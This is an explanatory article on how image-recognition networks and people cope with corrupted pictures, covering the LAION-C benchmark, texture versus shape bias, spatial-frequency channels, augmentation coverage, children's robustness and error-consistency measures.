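ImageNet-C's rule against training on its corruptions was easy to follow when models were trained on ImageNet. It became almost impossible when engineers began to train on images collected automatically from the web, such as the LAION collections, which hold hundreds of millions to billions of pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated images. If a model trained on LAION scores well on ImageNet-C, the reason may be either that it can handle unfamiliar corruptions or that it was trained on these same kinds. The 2018 training experiment shows how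 much this difference can matter.

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C, using corruptions artificial enough that they should be rare even on the web. They offered two further pieces of evidence that its images are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's. The first is that LAION-C is harder. With both tests reduced to the same 16 categories, the models' scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. This is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, since a test can also be hard because the damage leaves little to recognise.

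The other is a measure of distance between collections of images. A network converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its content, and the measure compares the average and spread of those numbers in two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C images are therefore less like typical web images than ImageNet-C images are, but this doesn't prove that nothing similar exists online. Photo mosaics and glitch art are both popular, and the team based one of the corruptions on a public program for making glitched pictures. The models probably had little practice with these corruptions, though perhaps they had some.

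### Six artificial corruptions

The six corruptions are Mosaic, Glitched, Vertical Lines, Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. Li and colleagues chose each to test a particular ability. Mosaic and Stickers contain fragments of other pictures, so an observer has to take in the whole image and ignore misleading details. Glitched and Vertical Lines destroy surface texture. Geometric Shapes covers the photograph with squares, circles and stars, from 150 at the first level to 1,000 at the fifth. It tests whether the observer can mentally complete a partly hidden object, which infants can already do. Luminance Checkerboard tests adjustment to local changes in lighting.

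At the fifth and strongest level, Geometric Shapes hides about 93% of the object and Stickers hides 92%, compared with 62% and 66% at the first level. The full set has 131,040 images, made from 273 photographs in each of 16 categories.

The team tested 58 models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in total. Each person worked on only two of the six corruptions, so each human average comes from about six people. Participants had 2.5 seconds per image, so any model that did better was outperforming people who had more than a glance at each image.

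Li and colleagues used ViT-H, a large vision transformer, to check that their images were solvable. It had been trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. Before any training on the corruptions, it scored 99.8% on clean photographs in the 16 categories, and its scores on the six corruptions, averaged over the five levels, ranged from 24.6% on Stickers to 88.2% on Luminance Checkerboard.

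The shape of its decline varied as well:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical Lines | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Mosaic | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% |

Under Vertical Lines, ViT-H's accuracy declined gradually, by between 10 and 19 points at each step. Under Luminance Checkerboard, it lost only nine points over the first four levels and then 34 at the fifth. This sudden drop may be partly due to the settings, because the fifth level allows a much larger change in brightness than the fourth. Under Mosaic, the model lost half of its remaining accuracy between the second and third levels and was not far above chance by the fourth.

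### Can one model match the best people?

Li and colleagues concluded that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. Their main figure supports this by comparing the best model with the best person on each corruption. The best model can differ between corruptions, so the figure shows that some model can match people on almost any of them, but not that one model can do so on all of them. Results for individual models, averaged over the five levels, allow a stricter test.

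| Corruption | Average person | Best person | ViT-H | EVA02-L | BEiT-v2-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 45.2% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 51.2% | 58.2% | 44.8% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 69.8% | 78.2% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 88.2% | 93.6% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
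| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 64.4% | 76.4% | 11.8% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 24.6% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Mean | 47.0% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

EVA02-L, a vision transformer trained partly by filling in hidden pieces of images, comes closest to passing. It beat the average person on all six corruptions, by 3 points on Mosaic and 42 on Geometric Shapes, and it beat the best person on four. It trailed the best person by half a point on Glitched, effectively a tie, and by 4.4 points on Mosaic, where none of the other 17 models with published averages scored higher than EVA02-L.

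Even the deficit on Mosaic may be due to chance. The best person classified 300 Mosaic images, which gives that score a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, and the top scorer in a group of six has usually had some luck. The "best person" column also combines scores from different people, so it sets a harder standard than any one participant met. On averages, then, the claim holds up fairly well, and EVA02-L nearly satisfies it alone. The claim is less secure at the extremes, because people outperformed every model at the highest level of Vertical Lines.

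A model can score well without recognising the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models did well on heavily covered pictures by using the background that remained visible. Those answers would still count as correct, but a model that relies on background might fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

### Overtaking people without becoming even

The table contains two pairs of corruptions that people found about equally hard, and the strongest models' scores differed widely within each pair, even though these models had overtaken people. People averaged 50.8% on Mosaic and 53.1% on Luminance Checkerboard, while ViT-H scored 45.2% and 88.2%, a difference of 43 points, and EVA02-L's scores differed by 40 points. On Stickers and Geometric Shapes, people's scores were within about five points of each other, while ViT-H's differed by 40 points and EVA02-L's by 36.

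EVA02-L's lead over the average person varied in size, but it never scored below them, so someone who relied on it would mostly be pleasantly surprised. BEiT-v2-L is more worrying. Its overall average of 47.7% is almost identical to the average person's 47.0%, and it was 15 points better than people on Stickers. But on Geometric Shapes it scored 11.8%, not far above chance, while people scored 34.3%, even though the two corruptions hide about the same share of the object. Nobody could have predicted from its overall average or its success with Stickers that it would do so badly with circles and stars.

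EVA02-L scored 78.2% on Glitched and 76.4% on Geometric Shapes, while people scored 71.0% and 34.3%, so people would look uneven on a scale built from EVA02-L's accuracy. The data show that models and people have different strengths and weaknesses, and that this difference did not disappear as the models' average accuracy rose.

The same is true of the two multimodal models, general-purpose systems that accept both images and text. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro a written list of the categories and asked for a one-word answer to each of 48,000 images. Both scored slightly above the average person overall. Gemini was 31 points ahead of people on Luminance Checkerboard and 25 points behind them on Glitched. GPT-4o was more even. Its scores on its best and worst corruptions differed by 44 points, compared with 42 for people, and it trailed the average person by at most 8 points.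 Newer models have since replaced these 2024 versions, so the scores serve only as a baseline for judging the newer ones.

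## Why do networks fail on some corruptions and not on others?

Every corruption removes some of the information in a photograph and leaves the rest. Blur removes the texture of a bear's fur but leaves its outline, while converting the picture to greyscale removes only the colour. An observer who recognises bears mainly by the texture of their fur will therefore do badly on blurred pictures and well on greyscale ones. Most explanations of uneven failure in networks are versions of this idea, but they differ on which cues networks rely on and why.

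A corruption can also add misleading cues. Noise covers a picture in fine speckle, and a network may treat the speckle as evidence for some category. This may be why AlexNet classified 92% of very noisy pictures as "bottle".

Photographs contain more usable cues than people notice. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on ImageNet pictures after filtering out nearly all of their content. A network given only blurry patches of colour still chose the right label out of 1,000 over 30% of the time. A network given only very fine detail, which people can hardly see, was right about 50% of the time. You therefore can't tell from a high score on clean photographs which cues a network uses. Training only reduces error on the training set, so a network can learn any cue that helps with that, even one that fog or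 noise would easily destroy.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answers during training but stops working when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep networks are symptoms of this one problem. It also notes related problems in comparative psychology and education, so shortcuts may be common to learning systems in general.

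Yin and colleagues describe an example from another team, which altered a collection of handwritten digits so that the position of a single pixel revealed each digit. Networks trained on these images did poorly once the pixel was removed. Finding one pixel is much easier than telling a 3 from an 8 by its strokes, and the pixel's position always matched the correct digit during training. Such a network would fail after a change that people would hardly notice, but it would probably still identify a digit smudged beyond human recognition if the pixel remained.

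The experimenters planted the pixel themselves, so there is little doubt that it caused the failure. The example doesn't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary photographs. Backgrounds are one likely source of shortcuts, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites evidence that networks can label the same object differently in different surroundings.

### A cat with elephant skin

Surface texture is the best-known candidate for a natural shortcut. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with cue-conflict pictures, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The 1,280 pictures combined objects and textures that four convolutional networks (CNNs) had all recognised when each was shown alone. Ten people saw each picture briefly and chose one of the usual 16 categories, after being told that there was no right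 answer.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. These made up a substantial share of the answers because many pictures were hard to recognise.

The same networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. But those images look so unlike photographs that the networks might have failed just because the images were unfamiliar. The conflict pictures reduce this problem by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another.

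Texture-like cues are good enough for ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can use small patches of a picture but not the spatial relations between distant parts. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. The team also repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a guide to the label. A BagNet trained and tested on the repainted pictures scored only 10% by the same measure.

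An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture in 81% of conflicts, compared with 22% when trained on the original pictures. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture must have come from the training pictures. The retrained network also handled almost every corruption tested better than the original network did, often about as well as people, though it had trained on none of these corruptions. It did worse than the original under blur, perhaps because paintings have many sharp edges. Training on the original and repainted pictures together lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong gains on all corruptions except zoom blur and brightness.

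Geirhos and colleagues concluded that reliance on shape is a "compellingly simple explanation" for human robustness. Because their experiment was an intervention, it shows that repainting made the network more robust. But the new preference for shape may not be the reason, since repainting also exposes a network to a huge variety of colours and brushstrokes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later work suggesting that repainting may improve robustness whether or not it increases reliance on shape. It also cites a 2024 study in which neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicted how well models handled new conditions.

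### Is it really texture?

Burgert and colleagues doubt that networks prefer texture. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict pictures also carried colour and bits of outline, and that it took up more area than the shape because it covered the background as well as the object. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. This last objection is fair, but it would be surprising if the icons alone produced a 96% preference for shape.

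The researchers replaced the conflict test with one that removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted smaller shapes too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They tested twenty people and twelve networks, and the people chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of the same observer's accuracy on the original pictures.

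| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training performed fairly well on smoothed texture but very badly on the 6-by-6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues infer that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the shapes of small parts) and are not inherently biased towards texture.

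Comparing the columns is risky, however, because the treatments differed in strength. By the team's measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. Comparing rows is safer because people and networks were tested on the same pictures. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depended on texture much more than people did. It also depended more on local shape.

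Part of the dispute is over the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted any region with a uniform pattern as texture, even a wall of repeated bottles, whereas Burgert and colleagues would presumably call the outline of each bottle local shape. Under either definition, the older networks relied heavily on small, local cues, which is enough to explain why noise hurt them so much.

People also kept 97% of their accuracy when the nine tiles were out of place, so they can't depend entirely on overall shape either. They could probably recognise a dog from the tile with its head. The conflict test measures which cue an observer prefers when two cues conflict, but robustness depends on whether the observer can recognise the object from whatever cues are left. People may prefer shape and still use texture well when shape is missing.

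Training also changed what the networks relied on. The two versions of ResNet-50 share an architecture, but the one trained with the modern recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle. The recipe combined several changes, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. CLIP came closest to people, but it differs from the other networks in both its data and its use of text, so this evidence is correlational. The team also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on aerial photographs and medical images. Smoothing did the most damage to the aerial networks, while removing colour did the most damage to the medical ones. The same corruption can therefore be harmless to one network and serious for another with the same architecture, depending on which cues were useful in its training set.

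### Fine and coarse detail

Shape and texture are hard to separate, so some researchers sort a picture's contents by size instead. Mathematically, any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths. Wide stripes, or low spatial frequencies, carry gradual changes such as the shift from a bright sky to dark ground. Narrow stripes, or high spatial frequencies, carry hair, small print and the crispness of edges. The usual unit of spatial frequency is cycles per image, the number of times a stripe pattern repeats across the picture.

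Blur removes fine detail. Random noise adds variation at all scales about equally, but photographs have much less fine detail than coarse, so noise obscures the fine detail first. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the coarse detail.

Yin and colleagues used this description to explain why training on noisy pictures made networks better at handling noise but worse at handling fog. They tested four networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to small photographs in ten categories. One network trained normally, another trained on pictures with random noise, and a third had a filter in front of it that removed fine detail. The fourth trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes that an automated search had picked to improve accuracy on clean pictures. The team removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the test included them.

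| Test pictures | Normal training | Noise training | Fine detail removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

Noise training raised accuracy by 25 points under shot noise but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 at low contrast. Average accuracy across all 15 corruptions rose from 77% to 83%. The lowest accuracy rose only from 54% to 57%, and the corruption that produced it changed from impulse noise to low contrast.

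The network with the filter is the most informative because it was never trained on noise and couldn't use fine detail, yet it showed the same pattern of gains and losses. On ImageNet, the team also tried the reverse filter, which removes coarse detail. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% in fog but fell from 45% to 40% under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the reverse filter gave no such benefit in fog. Because these experiments directly change which cues a network can use, they are some of the best evidence that cue reliance causes uneven failure.

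Frequency alone does not explain how networks handle fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. At the highest severity of fog, the network's accuracy fell from 74% to 46%, whereas it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that photographs contain so much coarse information that a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse detail. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to such noise destroying the normal statistics of photographs. In other words, the artificial noise matched the amounts of each stripe width in fog but not how the stripes line up to form a smooth haze.

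### How wide is the band?

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which spatial frequencies matter for recognition in people and in networks. They added noise to low-contrast greyscale photographs, one narrow range of frequencies at a time, and found how strong the noise had to be in each range to bring accuracy down to 50%. If a little noise was enough, they took that range to be important. A curve fitted to the results gives the observer's channel, the band of frequencies in which noise reduces accuracy most.

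The channel is the band of frequencies in which noise most harms performance. Its width is measured in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency. For 14 people the channel was one octave wide, about the same as earlier researchers had found for reading letters. For 76 networks the width ranged from 2.3 octaves to almost 6, which is a fivefold to about sixtyfold range of frequencies. The networks' wider channels would explain why certain kinds of noise ruin their performance and leave people's almost untouched.

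Sensitivity to noise at a frequency may not mean that a network was using information there, because a network that has never trained on noise may react badly to it at any frequency. The measurement is also coarse, with only seven frequency ranges and five noise strengths, so the human figure of exactly one octave looks more precise than it is.

Networks with narrower channels tended to choose shape more often in the conflict test. Channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks, and width, position and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. This evidence is correlational, and the networks also differed in architecture and training data. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. The one intervention in their study doesn't support this for adversarial attacks, because stronger adversarial training made the same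 ResNet-50 more resistant to attack while widening its channel further. A narrower channel may still help against ordinary noise, since more kinds of noise harm a network with a wider channel.

### Coverage by the training set

A network might also fail on a corruption just because nothing in its training set resembled it. In 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training on one kind of noise barely helped networks with another. Engineers later trained networks on altered copies of their training images, a method called augmentation. Accuracy on ImageNet-C improved a great deal, even though the altered copies did not include the test corruptions.

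Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that leaving the exact corruptions out of training was not enough. For example, an augmentation that overlays slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur. Networks trained with such augmentations did better on motion blur than a network trained on clean pictures, while networks trained with colour changes did not.

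To test this more widely, they needed a measure of similarity. They ran pictures through a network before and after a change, and recorded the average shift in the numbers that the network computes just before its final answer. If f(a) is that shift for one augmented sample *a*, and F(c) is the average shift for a corruption *c*, then

distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − F(c)‖ over all samples *a*

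The formula uses the closest sample rather than the average one because a few relevant examples seem to be enough for robustness. In networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy pictures was almost zero. A tiny share of noisy pictures in a huge web collection may therefore make a model robust to noise.

Mintun and colleagues then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the training pictures were more similar to the corruption, with rank correlations above 0.6. Brightness was an exception. Because the experimenters chose the training mixtures, they know the mixtures caused the differences in error. The correlation alone doesn't prove that similarity was the reason, but the experiment with impulse noise supports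 that explanation.

They also built a new test from 30 new corruptions, choosing the 10 that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training did about equally badly on both tests.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
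| AugMix (layers of simple changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Every augmentation tested had a higher error on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard training shrank from about 9 points to 1, so most of its success on ImageNet-C came from resembling the noise in that test. The broader methods kept more of their advantage. The new test isn't simply harder, because five other robust models, which didn't depend mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent decline.

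Training on a range of corruptions can improve accuracy on one that was left out. In an experiment in the appendix to their paper, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the available corruptions and tested them on the missing one. Accuracy on impulse noise was 90%, compared with 54% after normal training. That is far better than the 2018 networks did on a noise missing from their training. The two studies used different pictures, networks and severities, but the variety of noise in training could also matter. Yin and colleagues' training set still contained other kinds of noise, while the 2018 networks were trained on only one. Training on several related corruptions may help a network handle a new one of the same family better than training on one does.

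### What might make people steadier?

If networks fail when a corruption removes the cues they rely on, people must either rely on cues that corruptions are less likely to remove or have more ways to compensate for losing them. The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about networks, because nobody can retrain a human visual system from birth.

One possible explanation is contrast normalisation, which happens in the first stages of vision. Neighbouring nerve cells damp each other's responses, roughly by division, so a cell's output depends more on how its patch of the image differs from its surroundings than on the overall contrast. This should help in fog or at dusk. It is less clear that it would help against noise, which creates strong local contrasts. Yet people's lead over the networks of 2018 was small at low contrast and larger under noise, so normalisation is unlikely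 to be the main reason for that lead. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment, cited by Subramanian and colleagues, in which another team gave a network a first layer tuned like the first visual area of the brain. The network became more robust, but the experiment tested the tuning of the whole layer, not normalisation alone.

Feedback may also help explain the difference. Later stages of vision would form a guess about the object and send signals back to help earlier stages interpret an ambiguous image. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* notes that the long-range brain connections that may carry these signals keep developing through the first ten years of life. It also cites research in which children's recognition of objects in noise or clutter was not adult-like until at least the age of 10. This is only a correlation, and many other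 abilities improve over the same years. People also outperformed the networks of 2018 when they saw each image only briefly, with a noise mask to limit feedback. Unless the mask works poorly, feedback can't explain all of their advantage.

### How much experience do people need?

People may be robust because they have had so much practice. A child sees the same cup from many distances and angles, in sunlight and in shadow, which is a natural form of data augmentation. If robustness came from accumulating such experience, young children should be much less robust than adults.

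Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They made the task a game to keep the children interested. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons. Some children saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, while others saw jumbled eidolon images.

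The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on undamaged pictures. But their accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as adults' when the damage increased, and they were more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet. Much of the difference in overall accuracy between the children and adults came from particular categories. The children recognised only 36% of undamaged clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults at recognising airplanes.

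Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen. At 12 waking hours a day, a five-year-old has been awake for about 79 million seconds. Their lowest estimate counts one image a minute, which gives 1.3 million images, about the size of ImageNet's training set. Their highest counts every pause of the eyes as a new image, which gives about 200 million at the study's rate of 2.56 pauses a second.

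On the higher estimates of how many images children have seen, 4- to 6-year-olds had seen about as many as two ImageNet-trained networks had processed, counting repeats, but the networks were 15% to 30% less robust. The largest model, SWAG, scored within two percentage points of the 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had processed 7.2 billion images, while the teenagers had seen at most about 780 million. The comparison depends on how one counts images, and under one method a model trained on 14 million images was level with children of 6 or 7.

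The study suggests that human-level robustness doesn't require billions of images, and that people don't acquire it by practising with each kind of damage, since few four-year-olds have seen much salt-and-pepper noise. It doesn't show that experience is unimportant. Even the youngest participants had years of it, and a child who walks around a cup may learn more from those views than a network learns from the same number of unrelated photographs. The evidence is observational. Different children took part at each age, and the study can't separate what they inherited from what they learned before the age of 4. Because it tested only two kinds of damage, it also provides little evidence about how evenly children perform across corruptions.

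The finding seems to conflict with the research in which recognition was not adult-like until at least age 10, but the disagreement may come partly from what was measured. In Huber and colleagues' data, absolute accuracy on damaged pictures improved with age, especially between the two youngest groups, but the proportional loss in accuracy was already close to the adult level.

Another 52 children took the texture-shape conflict test. At every age, people chose shape in roughly 88% to 97% of conflicts, more often than any model in the study, including those trained on billions of images. So the preference for shape is in place by age 4, along with most of the robustness. This fits the idea that one supports the other but doesn't prove it.

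### Starting life with blurred vision

Newborns see poorly, and their eyesight takes a few years to become nearly as sharp as an adult's. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* describes a hypothesis that this early blur is useful, proposed by Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) and others. A baby who can't see fine detail has to recognise faces and objects by their overall arrangement. If the habit lasts after vision sharpens, the child should rely less on the fine detail that noise and blur destroy.

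Researchers can test part of this idea on networks by controlling the order of the training pictures. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, varied whether a convolutional network began with blurred pictures and how quickly the blur went away. As their title states, early blur helped the network learn categories. The experiment tests the effect of blur directly, but learning categories more easily is not the same as resisting corruption, and a network is only a rough model of a baby.

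The human evidence comes mainly from children who were born blind with cataracts and gained sight through surgery years later. Their eyes and brains had continued to mature, so they started with sharper vision than newborns have and skipped much of the blurred period. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that these children have trouble recognising faces and judging how facial features are arranged, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also spent years without useful sight, which could cause the same problems by itself.

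## Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. For example, each could recognise 80 out of 100 blurred photographs without missing any of the same ones. Some networks are now as accurate as people, but they could still be seeing in quite different ways.

So far, people's mistakes match other people's more closely than they match any tested model's. Some models trained on very large collections of images come closer to people than standard networks do. It is hard to say how much closer, because the usual measure is noisy and depends on accuracy more than it seems to.

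The idea of comparing observers image by image is older than deep learning. In the 1960s, David Green argued that psychophysics should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, not just averages, and called this approach molecular psychophysics. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied the idea to networks in *Beyond accuracy*, reasoning that two observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard. But observers with different strategies could make the same mistakes, just as two sorting programs can work in different ways and still always produce the same list.

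### Agreement beyond chance

Observers who are usually right agree on most images whatever their strategies are. If two observers are each 95% accurate, they agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never miss the same one. Error consistency corrects for this. It treats each answer simply as right or wrong, and the observed agreement is the share of images that both observers got right or both got wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their mistakes are unrelated, the agreement expected by chance is

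expected = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

and the measure is

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Statisticians call this formula Cohen's kappa. It gives 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and a negative number if the observers agree less often than they would by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each classify the same 100 images and each get 80 right.

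| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 images, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have missed about four of the same images instead of ten. The error consistency would have ranged from −0.25 if none of their mistakes had coincided to 1 if all 20 had.

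Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as a rate of copying. In their hypothetical case, a network copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a random share *c* of the images. On the rest, it is right or wrong independently of the person, but with the same accuracy. The two agree on every copied image and at the chance rate on the others, so the observed agreement is *c* + (1 − *c*) × expected. Putting this into the formula gives an error consistency of exactly *c*. A value of 0.375 would therefore mean that the network copied the person on 37.5% of the images. No real network does this, but the comparison makes the scale easier to read.

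### The ceiling set by accuracy

This interpretation is simple only when the two accuracies are equal. If they differ, the observers must disagree on some images, and the observed agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between their accuracies.

Suppose the person still scores 80% but the network scores 95%. The network makes five mistakes and the person makes 20. At best, all five of the network's mistakes are on images that the person also missed, which gives an observed agreement of 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.77, so the error consistency can't exceed (0.85 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. Even when this network makes mistakes only on images that the person also missed, its error consistency is lower than that of the network in the first example, which made half of its mistakes on images that the person got right.

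For a person who scores 80%, the ceiling changes with the network's accuracy as follows.

| Network's accuracy | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible error consistency | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

A network with 100% accuracy always scores 0, because it makes no mistakes that people could share. So a network that improves past human accuracy will tend to look less human on this measure, however closely its remaining mistakes match people's.

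Geirhos and colleagues worked out such limits when they introduced the measure. Klein and colleagues warn against taking any error consistency at face value when accuracies differ, and recommend using images that people get right half the time, because the copying interpretation then holds whatever the network's accuracy. But the ceiling remains, since a network that scores 95% on such images makes too few mistakes to copy more than a tenth of the person's results, so its error consistency can't exceed 0.1.

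### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency also doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a blurred truck for a car and a network mistakes it for an oven, the two count as agreeing because both were wrong. Xu and colleagues use two other measures that take the labels into account, both from a 2025 paper by Xu and a partly different team.

Misclassification agreement looks only at the images that both observers got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong label, beyond chance. The formula has the same form as before:

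misclassification agreement = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ (1 − expected matches)

Suppose that on the ten images both the person and the network missed in the first example, each answered "dog" five times, "cat" three times and "truck" twice, and their answers matched on six. The share of matches expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the misclassification agreement is (0.60 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62, or about 0.35. Because of this correction for chance, a network that calls everything a bottle, as AlexNet nearly did under strong noise, scores 0 even if people sometimes say "bottle" too.

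This measure is limited because it discards most of the data. With ten shared mistakes, one more match would raise the result from 0.35 to 0.52. On clean or lightly damaged images, observers who are usually right may share hardly any mistakes.

Class-level error divergence compares which categories two observers tend to confuse, rather than their answers to particular images. For each true category, it calculates the share of each observer's mistakes that went to each wrong label. It then measures how far apart the two observers' shares are using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the observers have no wrong labels in common. If a person's mistakes on trucks are half "car" and half "boat", while a network's are all "car", the divergence for trucks is about 0.31. The final figure is an average over categories, with more weight on those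 that produced more mistakes. A low value means similar mistakes, unlike in the other two measures.

The observers don't need to have seen the same images, so Xu and colleagues could use the measure to compare people's mistakes under blur with their mistakes under noise. But two observers can tend to confuse the same categories and still misclassify entirely different images of trucks.

The measure can also make accurate observers look alike. The calculation adds an imaginary count, usually half a mistake, to every label to avoid problems with empty categories. With 16 labels, that makes eight imaginary mistakes for each true category. If an observer misclassified only two trucks, the imaginary mistakes outnumber the real ones four to one, and they are the same for everyone. This may be one reason people's mistakes in different near-regime conditions looked so similar.

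### Networks that resemble one another

The 2020 study compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks on cue-conflict pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes, using the people's answers from the earlier texture experiments. It also included ordinary photographs, with data from only two people. On the cue-conflict pictures, an answer counted as correct if it named the shape.

On those pictures, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, which was eight years old by then, scored 0.080. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet had no higher error consistency with people on cue-conflict pictures or edge drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies.

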